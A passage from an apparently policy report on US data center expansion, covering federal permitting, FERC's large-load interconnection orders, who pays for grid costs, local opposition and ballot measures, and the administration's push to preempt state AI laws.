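Two changes to general rules could help more developers. In September 2025 the EPA said builders who didn't yet have an air permit could put up the parts of a project that don't emit pollution. A developer waiting for permission to run gas turbines could therefore build the data halls. The Army Corps of Engineers named data centers in its 2026 general permit for commercial development, which covers projects that destroy up to half an acre of wetland or stream.

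The EPA has not loosened every rule that matters. Its January 2026 decision on portable turbines made xAI's shortcut harder to copy.

When Kratsios declared the effort to cut red tape a success in January 2026, the order was less than six months old. He may have been right about how fast agencies changed their procedures, but the effect on construction is harder to establish because most of the data centers that opened in 2026 were probably under way before the order. A fair test would compare how long similar projects waited for federal approval before and after the order. It would also check whether the projects opened sooner, since getting a permit six months early saves no time if the developer is waiting two years for a transformer.

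### FERC and the connection of large users

Federal rules are more closely connected to delay on the grid, because FERC approves the procedures for connecting power plants. *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), blames the long wait for power on grid rules rather than engineering. That goes too far, given the shortage of transformers and turbines, but bad rules can add years to the wait.

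FERC had traditionally left the connection of large users to utilities and states. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to consider a rule for users of more than 20 megawatts that connect to the interstate transmission network, and to take final action by April 30, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOE Directs FERC to Take Action on Large Load Interconnection* (2025). FERC must consider the secretary's proposal and take final action, but it doesn't have to adopt the rule, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking* (2025).

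Wright acknowledged that FERC had not historically used such authority but maintained that the agency had it, according to *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), an alert by another law firm, Wright & Talisman. The legal dispute arises because federal law gives FERC control of interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states control retail sales and the siting of power plants. A data center falls on both sides of this division. It buys electricity at retail, but if it draws a gigawatt from the transmission network, it can also change the flow of power across several states, much as a large power plant does. FERC already regulates how power plants connect.

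FERC missed Wright's deadline. In April it announced that it would act by the end of June, according to Holland & Knight's *FERC to Act on Large Load Interconnection Docket in June* (2026). On June 18 it chose a narrower course than a national rule, ordering the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. FERC asked for changes in five areas:

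- faster and more efficient studies
- protection for other customers against shifted costs
- arrangements for on-site generation
- new services for users that can cut their demand
- a process for studying power plants that serve nearby data centers

FERC divided authority between itself and the states. According to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026), FERC claimed exclusive control over how grid operators study requests for transmission service to large users, what that service costs, and which grid upgrades it requires. States kept control over retail rates, who may sell power to a data center, and where developers may build.

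The Department of Energy (2026) welcomed the orders, but Sorg and Paullin (2026) wrote in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted. Foley & Lardner (2026) noted in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* that the orders themselves changed no rules. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to find them, Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

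The orders also leave out much of the country, covering about two-thirds of the electricity demand subject to FERC-regulated rates, according to Baker Donelson's *Speed to Power*. McGuireWoods (2026) reported that FERC kept Wright's original proposal open and did not rule out nationwide action later. Even a national rule might not reach most of Texas, because ERCOT's grid lies within one state and is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Texas has the longest known queue of data centers, and the state's regulators will decide how quickly it moves.

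Matthew Christiansen, an energy lawyer, expected legal trouble to come from the grid operators' solutions rather than FERC's orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*. FERC's treatment of an earlier PJM plan supports this view. To add data centers before there was enough generation for them, PJM wanted the authority to cut electricity to large users that had not arranged for matching new generation. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that this part intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

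In August, FERC (2026) gave PJM another 90 days to answer the June order. All six operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, according to Gayed. Under its proposal, PJM would study new power plants and large users together in a one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Gayed estimates that this would take about half as long as PJM's current process.

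PJM would also offer faster connections to users that can cut their demand within five minutes of an order. A user that failed once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end the service for that user. The cuts would be a condition of a service that users choose, unlike those in the plan FERC rejected.

MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, proposed a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000, a trivial sum for a company planning a gigawatt campus. Its proposal to make customers pay for grid upgrades even if they never build the data center would do more to deter speculative requests.

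Four operators would offer cheaper or earlier service that they could interrupt when power prices rise. According to Gayed, the cuts would begin at $25 per megawatt-hour in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, and at $250 in New England. If so, the Southwest Power Pool could interrupt service frequently, because wholesale prices often pass $25. Interruptions in New England would usually be the brief kind that the Duke University researchers had in mind, because prices usually reach $250 only when the grid is strained.

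More than 13 months after Wright's request, these proposals were still awaiting FERC's decision. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, so the first decisions should come in January 2027. A one-year study would be faster for PJM, whose latest group of power plants spent longer than that in system impact studies alone. But utilities would still have to build the upgrades afterward, and FERC left the approval of new power plants to the states.

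### Import tariffs, wind and solar

The administration's critics say it is worsening the shortage by taxing imported equipment and obstructing wind and solar power. Trump raised tariffs on steel and aluminum to 50 percent in June 2025, and two months later put the same rate on many copper products. Transformers and power cables use all three metals. The country also imports about 80 percent of its large transformers, according to a 2025 Wood Mackenzie estimate.

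The administration argues that tariffs will bring factories back to the US. Its July 2025 order has a similar aim and lets plants that make transformers, switchgear and chips qualify for faster permits and federal support. The administration has also made tariff exceptions for AI. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those for US data centers.

The tariffs probably raise the cost of data centers more than they delay them. If a gigawatt campus needed $1 billion of imported electrical equipment, a 50 percent tariff would add $500 million, or about 1 percent of the roughly $45 billion that the chips and site cost. AI companies would pay that to open a few weeks earlier. The tariffs could cause more serious delays if foreign manufacturers with full order books sent their transformers to other countries, or if utilities, which have much less money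 to spend, put off buying them. New American factories would eventually ease the shortage, but they too take years to build.

The charge about wind and solar concerns the power supply more directly. In July 2025 Congress and Trump shortened the tax credits for both, and the Interior Department began requiring its top officials to review decisions on wind and solar projects. The data center order doesn't name wind or solar among the power sources that get faster permits. It lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, and other "dispatchable baseload energy sources," meaning plants that can run around the clock and on demand.

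That wording contains the administration's reply that data centers need power at all hours, which wind and solar can't reliably provide. PJM's low ratings for solar and onshore wind partly support this. But those ratings are above zero, and solar farms and batteries can often open sooner than new gas plants, which face the turbine shortage. Solar farms and batteries also save fuel during the many hours when the grid isn't strained, and flexible data centers could use their power then.

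The administration has also delayed power projects itself. On December 22, 2025, the Interior Department halted work on five wind farms off the East Coast, citing national security risks, including radar interference. One of them was Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind, a 2.6 GW project already well into construction. PJM's 2025 ratings counted about 60 percent of offshore wind's maximum output toward meeting peak demand, or about 1.6 GW for this project. A federal judge let work resume in January 2026. The lost weeks mattered less than the effect on other developers, who now had to allow for the risk that the federal government would stop a project it had already approved.

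### Permitting bills in Congress

The halt also disrupted the effort to change permitting law. An executive order can tell agencies how to use their discretion, but only Congress can rewrite NEPA or limit lawsuits. In July 2025, Bruce Westerman, a Republican from Arkansas, and Jared Golden, a Democrat from Maine, introduced the SPEED Act to do both. The House passed it on December 18 by 221 to 196.

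The House version limits the effects that agencies must study to those a project directly causes. It shortens the time for suing over an approval from as long as six years to 150 days. It also makes it harder for courts to cancel a permit because of a flawed review, and for agencies to withdraw issued permits. Supporters argue that agencies write enormous studies because they fear lawsuits, and that investors need to know an approval will last. Opponents argue that shorter studies and fewer lawsuits would let agencies overlook real damage, and that people living near a project would have less chance to object.

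Wind and solar developers most wanted protection against withdrawn permits. But before the vote, Republican leaders added an exception that left the administration free to act against some offshore wind projects, and the main clean power trade group dropped its support.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Republicans needed Democratic support. Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, the leading Democrats on the energy and environment committees, suspended talks on a permitting deal after the Interior Department halted the five wind farms. They said they could not trust the administration to carry out a new law fairly. The administration's campaign against wind power thus set back a permitting law that would also have helped gas pipelines and transmission lines.

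That December, the House also passed the PERMIT Act, which narrows reviews under the Clean Water Act. Both bills could matter a good deal for a pipeline through wetlands or a power line across federal land. Neither would have changed Garcia Richard's decision in New Mexico, and neither takes zoning power away from counties, some of which have stopped approving data centers.

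## Local opposition and the question of who pays

At CES on January 7, 2026, Kratsios called the local level the biggest remaining challenge. He also wanted data centers to supply their own power so that other people's bills wouldn't rise. MeriTalk quotes him saying that pressing companies to do so was "something we're gonna be doing for a very long time ahead."

Ten months later, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry. Electricity costs were among the voters' main complaints, although researchers disagree about how much data centers have added to household bills.

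### How data centers raise other people's bills

A household's electricity bill covers the electricity itself, the power plants kept ready for peak demand, and the lines that carry the power. New data centers can raise all three costs. The cost of keeping plants ready is the easiest to see in PJM, where an auction sets its price.

In these capacity auctions, PJM pays plant owners in advance to be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every selected plant receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer, so when spare plants are scarce, a slightly higher forecast can raise the price of all capacity. If 5 percent more demand doubles the price, a household pays twice as much for capacity without using more electricity.

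The auction for the year starting in June 2024 cost $2.2 billion. The next one cost $14.7 billion, according to PJM's *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024). Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, calculated what that auction would have cost without data centers and attributed $9.3 billion of the total to them, RTO Insider reports.

That is 63 percent of the total cost, not of the increase. Without data centers, the auction would still have cost $5.4 billion, more than twice the previous year's $2.2 billion. Data centers therefore explain at most three-quarters of the $12.5 billion increase, and less if they had already raised the previous year's cost.

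Most of the $9.3 billion came from forecast demand for data centers that didn't exist yet. The monitor found that this forecast demand alone had raised the auction's cost by 115 percent, or about $7.7 billion. PJM has to buy capacity ahead of time because power plants take years to build. But utilities have forecast much more data center demand than market analysts have, so customers may be paying for capacity that nobody will need.

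The next three auctions cost about $16 billion each. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to data centers (Utility Dive, 2026). *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) gives the monitor's figure for the July 2026 auction as $6.3 billion. PJM had adopted a price cap after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. The cap limited how much data centers or anything else could add to the price, so the smaller amounts don't show that data centers were straining the grid less. Utility Dive reported that the cap reduced the cost of one auction by $3.2 billion. A cap saves customers money immediately, but it makes building the plants that would end the shortage less profitable.

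PJM (2025) expected its July 2025 auction to raise some customers' bills by 1.5 to 5 percent, even at the capped price. That is less than one might expect from the auction totals, because capacity is a fairly small part of household electricity bills.

Utilities also usually spread the cost of high-voltage power lines across all the customers in an area, since a line can serve everyone connected to it. As a result, other customers can help pay for a line built mainly for one data center. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that customers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion more in 2024 to cover transmission for data centers, according to Common Dreams.

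### How they can lower bills

Many of a utility's costs are fixed. A power line, for example, costs the same whether it is full or half empty, so a large new customer helps pay for the existing system. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 million megawatt-hours, and charges every customer the same rate. A data center drawing about 570 megawatts would buy another 5 million megawatt-hours a year. If fixed costs stayed the same, each customer's share of them would fall from $100 to about $67 per megawatt-hour.

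| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Megawatt-hours sold | Fixed cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 10 million | $100 |
| Data center needs $200 million a year of new equipment | $1.2 billion | 15 million | $80 |
| Data center needs $700 million a year of new equipment | $1.7 billion | 15 million | $113 |
| Utility spends $200 million a year, but the data center never opens | $1.2 billion | 10 million | $120 |

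Other customers gain as long as the data center adds less than $500 million a year in costs. That is most likely where the grid has spare capacity, and least likely in a region like PJM that is short of it.

The last row is the most expensive for everyone else, even though the utility spent relatively little. Watten, an expert, told Fortune (2026) that this could make data centers raise prices in a way they had not before. If the grid expands for AI demand that never arrives, the remaining customers must cover the cost.

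The California utility PG&E has said that each gigawatt of new data center demand may cut its customers' monthly bills by 1 to 2 percent, according to CloudHQ, a data center developer. Both companies benefit when data centers get built, but the Brattle Group, a consulting firm that looked at a wider set of cases, also found that savings were possible. It estimated that a large new user could lower other customers' rates by as much as 6 percent or raise them by as much as 9 percent, according to *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* (Roberts, 2026). Most of the difference depended on regulators' choices.

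### The Cornell study and its limits

The most widely reported estimate of who pays comes from Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, who published it in *Nature Energy* on November 9, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), they studied electricity demand and grid projects on four large US grids from 2020 through 2025. Their data covered roughly 4,000 data centers, some only proposed. The regional results cover parts of California, Texas, New York and PJM's territory. Transmission investment on the four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34 billion in 2025, and the researchers concluded that data centers drove much of the increase.

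Infrastructure costs tied to data center growth were an estimated $8.25 billion in 2025. Data centers paid $3.12 billion of that, or 38 percent, and residents paid most of the other $5.13 billion. One explanation is that many utilities divide costs according to past consumption, and a data center that hasn't opened has none. Residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio also helped pay for upgrades linked to data centers in Virginia. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that lower-income and rural households bore a disproportionate share.

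The study also estimated that data centers raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20 percent in the southern Bay Area, almost 17 percent around Dallas and Fort Worth, and 15 percent in Virginia. The researchers found no clear change in New York, which has fewer data centers. Arshad notes that wholesale prices make up only 30 to 50 percent of a household bill. If utilities passed on the whole increase, Virginia's 15 percent would add 4.5 to 7.5 percent to a bill.

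The 38 percent figure is easy to misread, because households can help pay for a data center's equipment and still save money overall. Whether they do depends on how their rates change. In the second row of the table, the data center buys a third of the electricity, so it pays a third of the $200 million in new costs and other customers pay the rest. Those customers' rate still falls by 20 percent, because the data center also pays a third of the old costs.

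Studies have mostly found that data centers have small effects on household electricity rates. This report relies on Bot Mutiny's summary for the USC study and on a Washington Post article, quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026), for the others.

| Researchers | What they compared | Effect on household prices |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and University of Pennsylvania | Data centers added from 2020 to 2025 | 4 percent of the total rise |
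| MIT | Data center growth from 2010 to 2024 | 2.1 percent higher |
| University of Southern California (USC) | A doubling of a utility's data center capacity | 0.62 percent higher |
| Electric Power Research Institute | A doubling of data center capacity from 2019 to 2024 | 4 percent lower |

*Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate as $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households and $5.40 for industrial customers. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year, close to the US average, would pay $17 more. Serguei Netessine, one of the researchers, blamed most of the rise in household prices on gas prices, an aging grid, and damage from storms and wildfires.

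These studies don't refute the Cornell study, because they measure retail prices, while the Cornell study measured wholesale prices and the division of infrastructure costs. A Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper is a closer check because it also estimates wholesale prices. It also found that data centers raised those prices substantially in Virginia, by more than 10 percent in its middle scenarios. But it found little effect in most of California, which makes Cornell's figure for the southern Bay Area less certain.

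National averages also don't show where power is short, and retail prices lag behind utilities' costs. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy reports that investor-owned utilities asked regulators for $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, the most since the mid-1980s, and that much of the cost has yet to reach customers. So data centers were probably a minor cause of higher bills nationally through 2025, and a larger one in PJM. The national average price could still rise as utilities recover their recent spending.

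Whatever the cause, households had reason to be angry about their bills, which rose about 27 percent from 2019 to 2024, compared with 19 percent for commercial and industrial customers. The Center attributes part of the difference to methods of dividing costs that have long favored large users.

### What the promises require

On January 12, 2026, five days after Kratsios spoke at CES, Trump wrote on social media that technology companies must "pay their own way" for data centers. The post was not binding, but Microsoft promised the next day to accept electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers.

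On January 16, the administration and the governors of PJM's states urged the grid operator to hold a special auction offering 15-year contracts to new power plants, and to charge the cost to data centers that had not arranged their own supply. They also wanted PJM to extend the price cap for two more auctions. Neither the president nor a governor can order PJM to do this, because PJM needs FERC's approval to change its market rules.

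PJM took up the idea of a special auction but needed months to design it. Its board proposed one in July, along with the plan for power cuts that FERC largely rejected in October. PJM sent the auction proposal to FERC by early August (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). It warned that the auction's success depended on states protecting retail customers from costs shifted onto them. PJM can bill a utility for new power plants, but state regulators decide how the utility divides that bill between data centers and its other customers.

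The Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 has the same weakness. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House, promising to fund the power plants and grid upgrades their projects need, including capacity they reserve but never use. If they keep that promise, other customers won't have to pay for data centers that don't open, as customers do in the last row of the first table.

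But the pledge is voluntary, and the companies that signed it don't set electricity rates. Utilities and state regulators do, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The White House’s next AI energy pledge targets the utilities*, so in July the White House invited utilities, data center operators and governors to join. Pineda (2026), in *Trump administration touts more support for reducing datacenter power costs*, reports more than 200 new signatories. Signing doesn't change rates, because a utility still needs its regulators' approval to charge data centers more, and in most states the governor can't order those regulators to approve it.

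Even a company that wants to pay its full share may not know how much that is. Kury (2026), in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, argues that nobody has settled how to calculate the cost of serving data centers, and that the full effect on prices may take years to appear. If 50 data centers together doubled the price of capacity in PJM's auction, for example, there would be no clear way to divide the increase among them, and each could argue that the price would have risen without it.

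In March, Kratsios repeatedly cited the pledge when asked about voters' fears over jobs, child safety and AI's effect on daily life, according to Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026). The pledge covers only electricity costs, so it did not address voters' other worries.

State rules, unlike the pledge, can bind companies. Arshad reports that some states now require data centers to bring their own power, and that Delaware was the first, in August 2026. Other states use minimum bills. In 2025, Ohio's regulators ordered new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Such a rule protects other customers if a data center opens late or runs well below capacity. But no state can fully protect its residents alone. Delaware belongs to PJM, so its households pay capacity prices that reflect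 demand from data centers in Virginia and Ohio.

Requiring companies to supply their own power, as Kratsios urged, may not protect households from higher bills. In *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills* (2026), Jeffrey Rissman and Eric Gimon of the think tank Energy Innovation argue that data centers with their own gas plants will raise energy costs for homes and businesses. The plants compete for the same gas that heats houses and generates much of the grid's electricity. A data center that stays off the grid also pays nothing toward the grid's fixed costs, so other customers miss out on the savings a large new user can bring by sharing those costs.

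The amount in dispute is small for the companies involved. The $5.13 billion that the Cornell researchers say others paid in 2025 is about 2.4 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. The companies could afford to cover it, but regulators would have to change how utilities charge for grid upgrades.

### Moratoria, lawsuits and ballot measures

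Residents who don't want to wait for new electricity rates can try to stop construction. A common method is a moratorium, a temporary halt on approvals while a county or town rewrites its zoning rules. A moratorium might last six months or a year. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, a year's delay costs the owner of a one-gigawatt data center about $5.5 billion, so a developer may build elsewhere instead.

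Developers can also sue, though a short moratorium is hard to overturn on constitutional grounds. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Developers have a better chance if local officials exceeded their powers under state law or skipped a required step, such as a public hearing.

An outright refusal can be easier to challenge in court. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a campus now intended for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. A small community may not be able to afford a long case against a developer with billions of dollars at stake.

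Opponents of data centers prevailed on 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3, 2026. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted several kinds of measures, including bans, limits on megawatts, zoning referendums, rules requiring voters to approve a data center, and purely advisory questions. These differ in legal force, since a ban keeps a developer out while an advisory vote only tells officials what residents think. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that the successful measures included bans and moratoria.

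Voters opposed data centers over energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years.

A 40-to-1 result overstates how unpopular data centers are nationally, because these questions tend to reach the ballot where people are already organizing against a project. Polls are a better guide. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61 percent of adults, and 70 percent of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area. The Pew Research Center found that more than half of Americans consider data centers mostly bad for the environment.

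The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that favors building data centers, also cites polling that shows wide opposition, but attributes it to media hype and a campaign against data centers. It says the link between data centers and rising electricity prices is statistically insignificant. That may be true of the national average, but it is hard to reconcile with the monitor's findings in PJM. Even if voters stopped blaming data centers for higher bills, they might still oppose them. Ryan Hledik of the Brattle Group told the Washington Post that people's reasons for opposing data centers had broadened to include the fear that AI will take jobs.

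Although Kratsios identified local opposition as the biggest challenge, the administration has so far left these local powers alone. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted laws on data center infrastructure, as Kratsios noted before a House subcommittee, according to Roll Call (2026). The framework that the White House sent Congress in March also lets states keep enforcing their zoning laws, Senator Josh Hawley said in Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’* (2026).

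### What communities get in return

The American Edge Project, a technology industry group quoted in *Dollars & Sense*'s *The High Costs of the Cloud*, calls data centers "job engines" for electricians, construction crews and engineers, and says they expand local tax bases. *Dollars & Sense* argues that the industry uses a lot of capital and little labor, so its benefits are narrower than its size suggests.

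The claim about jobs is much stronger for construction than for operation. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that building a typical data center takes about 1,500 workers at its peak, but running it takes only about 50. Electricians may find steady work in a region where companies keep building, as they have in Northern Virginia, but a rural county that gets a single campus can expect a few years of construction work and then a small permanent staff.

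Tax revenue is the better argument for most communities. A data center's expensive equipment can bring in a lot of property tax, and the facility adds little demand for local schools and roads. But many states and counties offer tax breaks to attract data centers, so how much a county receives depends on the deal. A county that gives up most of the tax has little to offer residents who object to the noise.

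Supporters of data centers say the country needs the computing capacity to stay ahead of China, even if a particular town would rather not have one. Each town can reasonably hope that the data center will go somewhere else, but if every town refuses, the country gets none. Opponents can accept this and still ask why their town should bear the noise and exhaust for a benefit that everyone shares.

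AI companies could respond to local opposition by paying residents, and they can afford it. Giving $1,000 to every resident of a county of 50,000 people would cost a developer $50 million. At Carnegie's rate, the owner of a gigawatt data center would lose that much in less than four days of delay. Payments might win over people who worry about their bills or taxes, but they would do less for people who object to AI itself or don't want to live beside gas turbines at any price.

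Local opposition limits AI growth nationally only if developers run out of other places with power, and so far they have found many. But Darbro reports that 67 percent of planned data centers are in rural areas and 39 percent are in areas that don't have one yet. Many of the next proposals will therefore go to local officials who have never had to decide on a data center, and whose voters have seen what other towns did in November.

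## State AI laws and the case for one national rule

The administration has left the zoning of data centers to states and counties, but it has tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI itself. At CES, Kratsios put this under the heading of innovation. He made the argument more fully at the House hearing a week later, which Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, published in full. It has four steps:

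1. States are passing AI laws that differ from one another.
2. A company that sells nationwide must obey all of them, and much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size.
3. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's money.
4. The patchwork therefore protects large companies from new competitors and slows American innovation.

Kratsios told the subcommittee that "deep-pocketed" technology companies cope best with such a system, while entrepreneurs have to find a way to comply with "50 different sets of AI rules."

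The table uses invented numbers to show how a fixed cost works. In this example, each ordinary state law costs any company it covers $40,000 a year in legal advice and record-keeping.

| Rules in force | Yearly cost to a startup with $2 million in revenue | Yearly cost to a company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ten state laws | $400,000 (20 percent of revenue) | $400,000 (0.0008 percent) |
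| One national law, as simple as a state law | $40,000 (2 percent) | $40,000 (0.00008 percent) |
| One national law, ten times as demanding | $400,000 (20 percent) | $400,000 (0.0008 percent) |
| Ten state laws that exempt small companies | nothing | $400,000 (0.0008 percent) |

Replacing ten laws with one simple law would save the startup $360,000 a year, perhaps enough to hire two engineers. But a single demanding law would cost it as much as the ten did, and states could eliminate the startup's whole expense by exempting small companies.

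### Which laws apply to startups

In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Many of these deal with a government's own use of AI or with one kind of product, such as companion chatbots. A startup whose software reads X-rays has no reason to study a law on companion chatbots, so few companies face close to 50 sets of rules.

The best-known state AI laws place few duties on startups. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, aim to prevent catastrophes caused by the most advanced models. Their main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

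SB 53 puts lighter duties on smaller developers, including reporting serious incidents, but only if they have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Doing that on H100 chips, rented for $2 an hour and running at 40 percent of their top speed, would cost about $140 million, so a startup with these duties can afford a lawyer to help it comply.

The two laws also overlap, because New York's governor negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. They still differ in places. For example, California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company can meet both deadlines by following the shorter one, so the second law costs much less to obey than the first.

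Kratsios's argument is stronger for laws on how companies train and use ordinary AI products. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI, whatever their revenue, to publish a summary of their training data. Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. It exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees from some duties when they used such systems, but not when they built them. Colorado had repealed the law by July 2026, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

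### What is known about the cost

Kratsios gave the subcommittee no figures on compliance costs. Most of the laws are too new for good measurements, so the nearest evidence comes from privacy law. In 2019, economists working for California's attorney general estimated that complying with the state's new privacy act would initially cost $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That comes to $5,000 per employee at a firm of ten and $400 at a firm of 5,000. These were forecasts, but they support the claim that compliance is a greater burden for small firms.

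Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the European Union's privacy regulation took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 percent. The market for those suppliers became about 17 percent more concentrated, and Google gained share. This suggests that regulation can protect large companies, as Kratsios says. But the European regulation was a single rule that replaced differing national laws, so a patchwork of laws can't have caused these effects. The finding is a better argument for light rules, or for exempting small firms, than for uniform rules.

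The last step of the argument, that the patchwork protects large companies and slows the country, has the least support. If state laws mainly shielded large companies from competition, those companies would have a reason to keep them. Yet OpenAI asked Kratsios's office for relief from state AI laws in March 2025. This doesn't disprove the argument, since large companies may also dislike paying to comply, but it suggests that startups would not be the only ones to gain from a federal override.

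The leading developers haven't visibly slowed either. Anthropic is based in San Francisco and is large enough to be subject to SB 53's main duties, and its revenue grew fivefold in the first five months after the law took effect. The law was clearly not a major obstacle, though Anthropic might have grown even faster without it.

### The December 2025 order

Congress had twice considered blocking state AI laws before Trump acted alone. The White House pressed for a ban in the budget bill of summer 2025 and again in the defense bill that December. According to McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*, lawmakers removed the language both times after opposition from both parties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in the summer.

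On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which appears in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It repeats the argument about startups and adds two others: that some states force ideological bias into AI models, and that some regulate business outside their borders. It then gives federal agencies several jobs:

- The attorney general is to create a task force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws in court.
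- The commerce secretary, in consultation with Kratsios and others, is to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list are to lose part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. Agencies are also to consider making other grants depend on a state's not passing or not enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission is to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
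- The Federal Trade Commission is to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs."

The order doesn't cancel any state law, and it couldn't. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but that generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by one. The administration therefore has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with existing federal law.

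Its argument about interstate commerce may be hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. The threat to funding could work without winning in court, because a legislature might drop a bill rather than risk the money. But states can contest that too, by arguing that Congress never attached such a condition to the funds.

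In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Constantin (2026) in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A month earlier, a federal proposal still singled out Colorado's discrimination law even though, as Sequeira notes, the state had already repealed it. The Justice Department formed another AI task force in November, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

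### The exchanges on January 14

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Kratsios she considered the order unconstitutional. She didn't defend every state AI law, and said California's governor had rightly vetoed some bills. But she objected that the administration had given itself the power to decide which state laws were too burdensome and to redirect billions of dollars accordingly. She also argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting their residents while passing nothing itself.

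Republicans had objected too. Lofgren quoted Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as saying that an executive order "can't preempt state legislative action." She also submitted a letter in which 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed hasty federal preemption, the legal term for overriding state law.

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said a House task force had produced 80 bipartisan proposals on AI and Congress had passed only one, the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent. He then asked which part of the Constitution lets the director of OSTP overrule state legislatures.

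Kratsios replied that he was "not actually responsible for that," because the commerce secretary would draw up the list of laws in consultation with him. When Beyer asked whether he would have a say in the criteria, Kratsios said the process was still to be determined. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked him what a "truthful output" was. He referred her to a White House budget office memo and said he wasn't familiar with its details.

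These answers didn't address the constitutional objection. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, came closer to doing so when he said the order acknowledged that Congress had to act. He wanted a federal "lane" for interstate commerce and a state lane for the rest, with the federal government setting the boundary first.

Kratsios had a better reply on Congress's inaction. He said the order required him and David Sacks to prepare legislation, and he offered to work on it with both parties. He stressed that their proposal would not override lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. But those exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, not to the lawsuits or the list of onerous laws.

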